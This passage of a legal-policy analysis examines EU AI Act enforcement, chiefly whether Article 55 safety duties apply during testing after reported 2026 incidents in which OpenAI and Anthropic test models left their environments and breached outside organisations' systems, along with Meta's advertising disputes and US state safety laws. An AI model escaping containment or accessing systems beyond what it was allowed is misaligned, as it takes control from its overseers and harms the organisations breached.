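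*Like Company* is slower than average, but not exceptionally slow for a copyright case. Preliminary references took about 17 months on average between 2022 and 2024, according to the Court's annual statistics. A Belgian case about payments to publishers and artists has a 2024 case number but got its Advocate General's opinion only on 19 November 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026)).

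The national court then needs time to apply the Court of Justice's answer. Beckmann (2026) reports that in a German dispute about television in a care home, also registered in 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on 30 April 2026 and the Federal Court of Justice gave its final judgment on 3 September.

If the Federal Court of Justice refers a question in Kneschke's case on 17 December, an answer would arrive in about May 2028 if the case takes the average time, more than six years after LAION copied the photographs. The ruling could still settle the legal test for all member states, for example by deciding that an opt-out is valid only if software can interpret it and act on it. National judges would then have to decide whether software could do that when each disputed copy was made, and the AI Office would have to make the same assessment for the crawlers that providers use in 2028.

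## Whether safety duties cover models still being tested

In summer 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and reached the systems of outside organisations. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control. But the Act's research exemption excludes much of the research, testing and development that happens before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 applied to these tests, and a national court could have to decide the question before the Commission does.

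### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office's first requests for information, in August, went beyond the incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Commissioner Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape, as well as external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

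The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. The requests included questions from the scientific panel and covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

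On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission opens proceedings, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August entitles the companies to access the file and respond to preliminary findings in writing (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

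Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). In Dublin on 14 October she added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Whether the rules are adequate depends partly on how far the research exemption extends.

### The argument that the exemption applies

Article 2 of the Act contains two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. That exclusion is unlikely to help a company that was testing a model it meant to sell.

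Article 2(8) is much broader, excluding "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market, whether or not the developer has commercial plans. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A model that leaves a test environment by itself hasn't been placed on the market, because nobody has supplied it.

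Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the legislature never foresaw models escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

The Commission's powers also fit this reading. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that are still in testing. For example, the Office can have a model withdrawn or recalled, but neither measure has much effect if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can also say it has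 shut down one model and is using another.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test once the model reached another organisation, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan trials of the kind the Act describes. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, similarly suggests that technical checks without a clinical purpose may remain part of development even when they take place in a live setting.

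### The argument that Article 55 applies

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its placing on the market and its use. The word "development" would add very little if the duty began only at release. The recitals also support applying the duty before release. Under recital 114, providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and under recital 115, they should report a serious incident that the "development or use" of their model causes.

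The Commission adopted this reading in its 2025 guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk, including loss of control, lasts from then until the provider retires the model. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, also covers the whole lifecycle. Signatories agree, for instance, to carry out lighter evaluations at set points during development and to reassess the risks after a serious incident.

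The Commission has already applied this view to incident reports. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which models being tested interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. The report could be required only if the duty covers at least some events during testing.

These arguments have limits, because neither the guidelines nor the voluntary Code can enlarge the Act's scope, and the Court of Justice does not let a recital override an article. The Commission's best argument therefore remains the word "development" in Article 55, but Article 2(8) exempts the activities it covers from the whole regulation, including Article 55.

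An unnamed Commission official took a narrower view, telling Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident had affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Act doesn't say that an escape ends the exemption for testing, though the comparison makes practical sense. Under Article 2(8), the exemption ends when the developer places the model on the market, and causing harm in Europe doesn't count as doing so.

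The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is closer to the text of Article 55, but it conflicts with the official's assurance that the Commission won't enforce during testing. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act, also believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs. His examples include recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves open what the Commission can do before a model reaches the market.

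The three approaches give different answers:

| Situation | Duties start at release | Duties apply if an escape affects the EU | Duties apply from the start of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model leaves its test and harms a German company, and the developer then scraps it | No | Yes | Yes, at least if the developer had planned to release it |
| A model leaves its test, affects only organisations outside the EU, and later goes on sale in the EU | Only from release | Only from release | Yes |
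| A new version of a model already on sale in the EU leaves its test and affects nobody there | Only if it counts as the same model | Probably not | Yes |

The last situation could matter a lot, because the Commission treats versions that a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, two OpenAI models powered the agent that breached Hugging Face. If either was a new version of a model already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption.

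A compromise would give effect to both articles. A provider that releases a model would have to show that it managed the risks from the model's development, including earlier tests, but Article 55 would not apply to a model that never reached the market. This is probably the best reading of the text. Awkwardly, though, a developer that abandons a model after a serious incident would owe fewer duties than one that fixes the problem and releases the model. A developer could also keep its most dangerous model for internal research indefinitely without falling under Article 55.

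Timing is another obstacle to a fine. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could argue that a fine would punish its conduct retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the company's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date. Civil courts don't face this problem when they award damages, because damages are not fines.

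### A breached company sues first

Suppose a model under test in California reaches the network of a logistics company in Bremen. The model reads confidential files but deletes nothing. The company shuts down its network for three days, pays for an investigation and sues the developer in Germany for €2 million. German law would normally govern the claim because the damage occurred in Germany, even though the test took place in the United States.

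The company might need the AI Act only if its losses were purely financial, because German negligence law generally does not cover such losses. If the model had destroyed data, the company could have sued for ordinary negligence, and Article 2(8) would not have prevented this because it limits only the AI Act. But the company may have suffered only financial losses. It would then have a much stronger reason to argue that Article 55 protects it, assuming the article can support a private claim, and the judge would have to decide whether the duty applied during testing.

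The same question arises in product liability law, which only individuals can use. Gori notes that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether an AI developer should only have to say that it did not want the incident to happen, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with such claims more directly.

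Judges in California may assess the safety of the tests before anyone in Europe does. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

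California's attorney general also sued OpenAI on 16 November to force it to change its business practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

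Neither lawsuit depends on the AI Act's research exemption in Article 2(8), so a Californian ruling would not settle what the exemption means. But the lawsuits could produce evidence about how OpenAI ran its tests, and the company in Bremen could try to use that evidence.

A German judge may have little time to rule before the Commission opens formal proceedings, after which the court might have to wait. The court would have more freedom in a lawsuit over a different incident. For example, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test, but the reported plans for formal investigations concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

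### If the court and the Commission disagree

Suppose that, before the Commission opens a case, the German court finds that the research exemption applies and dismisses the Bremen company's claim. A year later the Commission fines the developer for failing to assess the risks of the same test. The judgment does not prevent the fine, because the Commission may contradict a national court.

If the company's appeal is still pending, the higher court would very probably have to follow the Commission's decision, or wait if the developer challenges the fine. If the judgment is already final, the company will probably get nothing, because EU law does not generally require courts to reopen final judgments and German law allows it only on narrow grounds. Another victim of the same test that had not yet sued could still rely on the Commission's decision, and would therefore be better off than the company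 that sued first.

The developer would probably argue in its defence that it was not negligent, because a court had read the exemption the same way. Competition law suggests that this argument would be difficult to make. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a fine on the ground that a lawyer or a national competition authority had wrongly considered its conduct lawful. A judgment might carry more weight than a lawyer's advice, but this one came after the test, so the developer could not have relied on it. Its defence would be stronger for tests it ran after the judgment.

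If the developer challenges the fine, the EU courts can settle what Article 2(8) means. The Court of Justice might confirm the fine, or annul it and agree with the German court. Either ruling would give judges and the AI Office an answer for later cases.

Suppose the German court applies Article 55 and awards the Bremen company €2 million, but the Commission closes its investigation because it considers the test exempt. The judgment stands, since closing an investigation is not a finding that the developer complied. The question may never reach the EU courts through the Commission's case, because the developer has no fine to challenge.

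The developer can appeal and ask the higher German court to make a preliminary reference. If no court makes one, the developer remains subject to two readings. Withdrawing its products from Germany could avoid the stricter reading in a dispute over a training summary, but not here, because the model that caused the damage was never on sale there. Any future test that harmed a German company could lead to another claim, wherever the test took place.

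## How developers respond to conflicting rulings

A developer that faces two readings of the same duty can often satisfy both by following the stricter one. In the Munich example, the provider could publish the fuller training summary. Complying with both is impossible only when one body orders what another forbids. For example, a court might order a provider to publish the tests behind its risk assessment, while the Commission tells it to keep them confidential because they could help someone build a weapon. The provider then has to get one of the orders changed.

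In 2025, OpenAI came close to facing contradictory legal duties in the United States and Europe. In May, a federal court in New York hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. Under the GDPR, Europeans can demand that a company erase their data. The GDPR lets companies keep data they need for legal claims, but OpenAI would have had to persuade European authorities that this exception covers a lawsuit in New York. OpenAI kept the conversations while it fought the order, and its duty to store new ones ended in September.

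Disputes over Articles 53 and 55 should mostly be about strictness, because these duties set minimums and seldom stop a provider from doing more.

### One version for everyone, or one for each place

Following the strictest reading everywhere makes sense when most of the cost of complying is a one-off. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks during the country's temporary ban in 2023. When OpenAI restored access, it gave people across Europe, not only Italians, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Once the form existed, extending it beyond Italy cost little.

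A regional version makes more sense when every additional user costs the company money. Booking.com, for instance, dropped its narrow price clause in Germany but kept it wherever it could. Meta's advertising on Facebook and Instagram is the best-documented case of this kind and involves several authorities with different demands.

### Meta's advertising model from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Meta lost two legal bases for personalised advertising. In January Ireland fined it €390 million for relying on its contract with users. Meta switched to "legitimate interests" in April, but Norway rejected that basis in July and imposed a penalty of 1 million kroner (about €90,000) a day. On 27 October the European Data Protection Board ordered a ban across the EEA.

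Three days later Meta announced a paid subscription. From November, European users had to either consent to full personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone, for a service without ads. BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) describes this mainly as a response to the DMA, whose duties were about to apply. The timing suggests the Board's ban mattered at least as much. Meta cited changing European regulation, but the fee also protected its revenue, since most people would rather accept ads than pay.

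BEUC and 19 of its members complained about the new model to the EU's network of consumer authorities in November 2023, and eight members complained to data protection authorities in February 2024. In April 2024 the Board advised that, in most cases, large platforms could not obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between consenting and paying. In November 2024 Meta cut the web price to €5.99 and added a free option with less personalised ads. Users reached this option only on a later screen, and its ad breaks interrupted their browsing.

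In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million over the 2023 model because Meta had not offered users who refused consent the less personalised but equivalent service that the DMA requires (SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025)). The Commission reserved its decision on the 2024 version. In June, after Meta proposed only limited changes, the Commission warned it of possible daily fines, according to Republic World's *Meta To Offer Choices on Personal Facebook, Instagram Ads in Europe*.

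Meta then made a further concession, promising that from January 2026 users could choose between sharing all their data and sharing less. The European Commission acknowledged the promise on 8 December 2025 in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*. Meta also kept the paid subscription, according to heise online's *DMA*.

BEUC is still dissatisfied. It took screenshots of the new version in January and found that users still had to choose between paying and seeing ads before they learned about the less personalised option, which still had ad breaks. It called on the Commission to impose daily fines where appropriate. BEUC is a complainant, so its legal conclusions are one side's view, but its description of the screens is specific enough to check. The consumer authorities' case was still open in early 2026. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had also asked the EU Court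 of Justice whether advertising a service as "free" misleads consumers when the company profits from their data.

The fines came to €590 million, not counting Norway's daily penalties. The authorities' demands differed in strictness but did not contradict each other. Meta could probably have met nearly all of them in 2023 by offering a free, less personalised version of equal quality on the first screen. It made a narrower change each time, probably because less personalised ads earn less per user. After three years, Facebook and Instagram have a European version, and regulators and Meta still disagree about whether it complies.

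Meta took a similar approach to rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, first banning them and then replacing the ban with fees. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission decided that the fees did not restore meaningful access. It ordered Meta to bring back the old terms, including free service messages, for up to three years while it investigates.

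### Late and missing releases

Developers can also keep a product out of the EU. Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, on 8 September 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026) and brought it to the EU on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). Meta may have needed the three months for legal checks, but companies also stagger launches to translate a product or to limit demand on their servers.

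Meta's reason for restricting Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a little clearer. The licence bars EU-based companies from directly using the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), although Europeans may use products built on them. Meta had announced this policy in July 2024 and blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. It had paused its plan to train on European users' posts a month before that announcement, so the dispute over data protection was probably a larger factor than the AI Act, whose duties on models did not yet apply.

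European users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to EU law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anyone counting the models unavailable in Europe that month could easily have attributed these absences to EU law by mistake.

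None of these is a clear case of a developer withholding a model because a court and the Commission interpreted the AI Act differently. Meta's complaint about unpredictability suggests that legal uncertainty can delay releases, but Meta has an interest in looser rules.

### Going to court and choosing a home country

Companies sometimes win when they challenge decisions in court. OpenAI got its €15 million Italian fine annulled in March 2026. In June, an EU court partly ruled for Meta in a dispute with the Commission over the DMA (Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026)). Companies usually say they sue because a decision is wrong or the law is unclear. Delay is another likely motive, since a company can use the money until it pays the fine.

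OpenAI's win in Rome depended on its Dublin subsidiary, but it may have chosen Ireland for reasons other than escaping the Italian authority. Dublin offers English-speaking staff, low corporate tax and a large technology industry, and OpenAI announced its office there in September 2023, before Italy opened penalty proceedings.

Moving to another EU country would not change a provider's regulator under the AI Act or prevent lawsuits elsewhere. EU rules on jurisdiction generally let a claimant sue over a wrongful act where the harm occurred, so a competitor in Hamburg could still sue a Dublin company in Germany. The main advantage of a favourable home country would be that the provider could ask a court there to declare it compliant.

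### Signing the Code of Practice

Developers differ in how much of the Code they have signed. In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list. The first signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed.

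Anthropic said it signed the Code because it advances transparency, safety and accountability. Signing also required few changes from Anthropic, which had published its own safety policy since 2023 and already did much of what the safety chapter requires. The Commission's promise to focus on whether signatories follow the Code was a further incentive to sign.

xAI said it supported AI safety (The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but called the rest of the Code "overreach". By leaving out the copyright chapter, it also avoided specific promises about crawlers and opt-outs while courts were still deciding what counts as an opt-out.

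Meta objected that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Meta also cited legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land. That reason is hard to take at face value, since a company worried about uncertainty gives up some protection by not signing. But Meta was already in several disputes with European authorities, and it may not have wanted to give them or private claimants written promises to use against it.

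Under EU consumer law, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to influence their decisions. A developer that tells customers it has signed the Code could therefore be sued for breaking it, and the claimant would not have to show that Article 55 protects individuals.

Developers can also reduce some duties by publishing a model's weights. For Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model, this choice probably matters less than Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Constantin argues that it decides Meta's duties under the Act, but the exemption for open models does not apply to models with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude, as Meta claims, it very likely carries that risk.

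### One safety document for the EU and the US states

Safety documents are the best test of whether differing demands produce a common standard, because developers now have to write them for several governments. California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares their requirements with those of the EU:

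| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Usual time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
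| What large developers publish | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |

All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They impose their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

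OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both its safety framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. Its definition of systemic risk includes California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers but SB 53 does not. New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of framework as SB 53, so the document should need few changes to meet it.

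Anthropic similarly has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", separate from its voluntary safety policy. Blockchain News claims that this framework covers SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention the last two. It also does not list harmful manipulation among the risks covered, though Anthropic may address that risk in the version it gives the AI Office.

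OpenAI, at least, publishes a common document, but EU regulators also receive material that the public doesn't see. Under the Code, a signatory shares its full framework with the AI Office and submits a detailed report before it places a high-risk model on the market. California's publication rules do not conflict with this, because a developer can redact sensitive details from what it publishes.

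Legislators brought about much of the convergence. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The two laws now require identical frameworks. CSIS found that state laws and the EU Code are generally similar on safety frameworks, transparency, risk assessment and mitigation, but differ in which models, risks and harms they cover.

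A developer that wants to follow the strictest rule everywhere therefore has to combine laws, taking the list of risks from the EU, the audit from Illinois and most of the reporting deadlines from New York. California and New York also require large developers to report every three months on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company that covers internal use in its shared document has already done some of the work that Article 55 would require before release, even if a European court decides that the research exemption applies.

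The common document also leaves room for different interpretations. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. A German judge might decide that Article 55 requires testing before release. OpenAI would then have to add those tests to a document it also uses in California, or write a separate one for Europe.

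New York has avoided this kind of disagreement between regulators and private claimants because the RAISE Act expressly bars private lawsuits under it, as Morrison Foerster notes. On 17 November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, and developers have until 1 January to register (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

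Congress could still replace the state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The state laws remained on the books in November.

### What an injunction in one country might cost

Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so that the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. A consumer group wins a lawsuit in Germany, and the court bars the provider from offering its model there until it adds safeguards against harmful manipulation. The Commission has not decided whether Article 55 requires these safeguards. The provider compares its options over three years, using invented figures:

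- It earns €100 million a year in profit from the model in Germany.
- The safeguards cost €60 million a year. They cost about the same for Germany alone as for the whole EU, because most of the money goes on testing.
- An appeal costs €5 million and takes two years, including a reference to the Court of Justice. The provider has a 50% chance of winning, and the ban applies in the meantime.
- If it loses the appeal, it spends the third year either using the safeguards or staying out of Germany, whichever is cheaper.
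- Unless it adopts the safeguards immediately, there is a 10% chance that the Commission fines it €150 million. This adds €15 million to the expected cost.

On these assumptions, an appeal costs €250 million: €200 million in lost profit, €5 million in legal costs, €30 million for a 50% chance of having to pay for a year of safeguards, and €15 million for the possible fine. The table compares this with the other options, then shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

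| Response | Original assumptions | German profit is only €40 million a year | Appeal court suspends the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguards across the EU | **€180 million** | €180 million | €180 million |
| Leave Germany for three years | €315 million | €135 million | €315 million |
| Appeal | €250 million | **€120 million** | **€50 million** |

With the original figures, the provider follows the German ruling throughout the EU, although no other court or authority has adopted it. It would choose differently if it earned less than €65 million a year in Germany, or if it could keep selling there during the appeal.

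The maximum fine has a limited effect on which response is cheapest. If the Commission's possible fine were €600 million instead of €150 million, the expected cost of appealing or leaving would rise by €45 million, but the cheapest response in each column would stay the same. With the ban suspended, adopting the safeguards immediately would be the better choice only if the chance of a maximum fine exceeded about 24%.

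A strict ruling in a large country is therefore more likely to change a provider's conduct across the EU than the same ruling in a small one. If a court in Malta read Article 55 as the German court did, the provider might stop offering its model there.

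## Whether divergent rulings make AI models less safe

A provider that adopts a German court's safeguards throughout the EU meets the strictest reading of Article 55, but its models become safer only if the safeguards work. A developer may also test a model very well and still fall short of compliance because it documents the tests badly. Anyone who wants to know whether conflicting rulings affect safety therefore has to measure safety separately from compliance.

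### What to measure

Article 55 points to four outcomes that an outsider with enough access could check:

| Outcome | What to measure | How a provider could comply on paper without it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of evaluation | Expert hours spent on testing, and dangerous abilities that outsiders later find and the provider missed | Run a widely accepted test that is too easy |
| Speed and candour of incident reports | Days from discovery to report, and important facts missing from the report | Report on time but leave out the cause |
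| Strength of mitigations | Time that skilled testers need to get around the safeguards | Install a filter that users can easily bypass |
| Security | How close a hired team of attackers gets to the model's weights | Hold a security certificate but leave a known weakness open |

The number of incident reports alone is a poor measure of safety, because it rises both when developers become more candid and when more incidents occur.

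Diesel cars show that a product can meet a legal pollution limit and still pollute heavily in use. EU law limited the nitrogen oxides (NOx) that a car could emit during its approval test. In a lawsuit by about 1.6 million British car owners, both sides agreed that the cars in dispute did not have to meet those limits outside the test, according to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026).

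### How a firm responds to an uncertain standard

A firm that doesn't know how much care the law requires may take too much or too little. The classic account is by Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. In their theory, a firm picks the level of care that minimises:

cost of care + (chance of liability × penalty)

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, put this in terms of the risk *x* that a firm imposes on other people. The firm chooses *x* to maximise:

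B(x) − F(x)L(x)

B(x) is what the firm gains by running the risk, such as the money it saves on testing. L(x) is the expected harm to others, which the firm must pay for if a court finds it liable. F(x) is the chance that the court will set the permitted risk below x.

For society, the best level of risk is *x\**, where slightly more risk would benefit the firm exactly as much as it would harm others. Whether the firm goes beyond *x\** depends on this expression:

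[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

L′ is the extra harm from slightly more risk, and F′ is the extra chance of liability. The term before the minus sign is the extra harm the firm expects others to bear because a court may not hold it liable, which encourages it to take more risk. The term after the minus sign is the firm's reward for caution, since reducing risk makes it less likely to pay anything. The firm takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

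Calfee and Craswell show that a court's mistakes don't cancel out, even if it is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Firms then tend to take too much care, but they may take too little where the best level of risk is close to zero. Helping someone build a biological weapon is presumably a risk of that kind, so firms may take too little care over some of the worst dangers that Article 55 covers.

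The effect of legal uncertainty also depends on how a court calculates damages. If a liable firm pays only for the harm above the permitted level, a slight breach costs it almost nothing, and uncertainty can only reduce the care the firm takes.

In this invented example, a provider chooses between three levels of testing. Thorough testing is best for society, because exhaustive testing would prevent too little additional harm to justify its cost. If the law clearly required thorough testing, the provider would choose it at any of the three penalties. But the law is unclear, so the provider has to guess what a single enforcer will demand. The last three columns show the cost of testing plus the expected penalty, with the cheapest choice in bold.

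| Testing | Cost | Chance that the enforcer finds it inadequate | €40 million penalty | €60 million penalty | €100 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | €10 million | 90% | **€46 million** | €64 million | €100 million |
| Thorough | €30 million | 50% | €50 million | **€60 million** | €80 million |
| Exhaustive | €60 million | 10% | €64 million | €66 million | **€70 million** |

The same uncertainty leads to too little care, the right amount or too much, depending on the penalty. Now keep the penalty at €60 million and add a court that interprets the duty independently of the Commission, with the same chances of finding each level inadequate:

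| Testing | Commission only | Commission and court, but the provider pays only once | Commission and court, each with its own penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | €64 million | **€69 million** | €118 million |
| Thorough | **€60 million** | €75 million | €90 million |
| Exhaustive | €66 million | €71 million | **€72 million** |

If the provider pays only once even when both the Commission and the court find a breach, disagreement between them makes it less careful. With thorough testing, the chance that at least one of them finds a breach is 75%, up from 50% with the Commission alone. With basic testing, the chance was already high and rises only from 90% to 99%. Thorough testing therefore lowers the chance of paying by 24 percentage points instead of 40. If the court always agreed with the Commission, the provider would face the same costs as with the Commission alone and would stay with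 thorough testing.

When a court and a regulator can both impose a penalty, the provider becomes more careful because it faces twice the penalty, not because the two disagree. Its expected costs would be the same if they always agreed. The results are close enough that slightly different numbers could change them. Even so, they show that offsetting damages, as Clopton advises courts to do, can weaken the incentive that a second enforcer provides, though it is fairer to the company.

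The move to basic testing makes the model less safe. Exhaustive testing mostly wastes money, but it could also reduce safety if the provider moves staff to it from work on another risk.

Firms can dislike uncertainty even when it hardly changes their behaviour. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a rational firm may comply slightly more or slightly less when uncertainty grows, but its expected costs clearly rise. This helps explain why large companies sometimes accept a less favourable rule if it is clear. Meta's complaint about Europe's "unpredictable" rules is therefore weak evidence on whether such rules make models more or less safe.

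### Ways that disagreement could affect safety

A provider that fears lawsuits may write less down. An engineer's memo predicting that a safeguard will fail is useful to the AI Office, but it is also strong evidence for a claimant. The memo would help a claimant just as much if the court and the Commission agreed, so most of this effect comes from private lawsuits rather than from disagreement between the two. Disagreement adds to the effect mainly when a provider tells the AI Office something that the Office considers harmless but a court might not. Withholding information is also risky, because the Commission can fine a provider for giving it incomplete or misleading information.

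Conflicting demands could also move safety staff from testing to paperwork. Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) recounts in *Various Claimants and Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, the British diesel case, that the experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages, not counting appendices. A similar case about Article 55 would need help from safety staff, the few people who understand a model's dangers. OpenAI or Google can hire more of them and use one safety document in several places. The problem is worse for a small developer whose only expert on biological risk has to spend months preparing for court.

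A provider might also delay a fix until a court has ruled, especially if the fix would look like an admission. American federal courts reduce this problem by refusing to treat later safety improvements as proof of negligence. Some companies act early anyway, as Mercedes did when it removed one device in December 2015, more than ten years before the High Court found it unlawful.

A court can catch a regulator's mistakes, but only if the court itself is right, and it may well be more lenient than the regulator. Someone also has to bring the case, and the people at risk may not know what the AI Office has accepted.

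Court cases can also bring out evidence. In the British case, the parties examined the original engine software, reinstalled old versions on sample cars, and tested the cars in a laboratory and on the road. But the trial began ten years after the Volkswagen scandal, and the court found that none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. It could be just as hard to establish how much a single safeguard reduces the danger of an AI model.

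### Diesel emissions

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. Some of its engines detected the official emissions test, ran cleanly during it and then switched to a dirtier mode. EU law bans such "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions, and defines them as parts of a car's design that reduce the effectiveness of emission controls in normal use. Authorities and courts later disagreed about whether the law also bans software that does not detect a test but cleans the exhaust less in some everyday conditions.

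Volkswagen replaced the software, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the update for one version of the VW Golf Plus. The update contained a "thermal window", which reduces exhaust cleaning at certain temperatures, including lower ones. Volkswagen and the authority considered this lawful because it protected the engine.

The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe challenged the approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-873/19* (2022) that recognised environmental groups must be able to bring such a case, and that software which reduces exhaust cleaning at usual temperatures and for most of the year is an illegal defeat device. In February 2023 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht (2023), an administrative court, annulled the approval.

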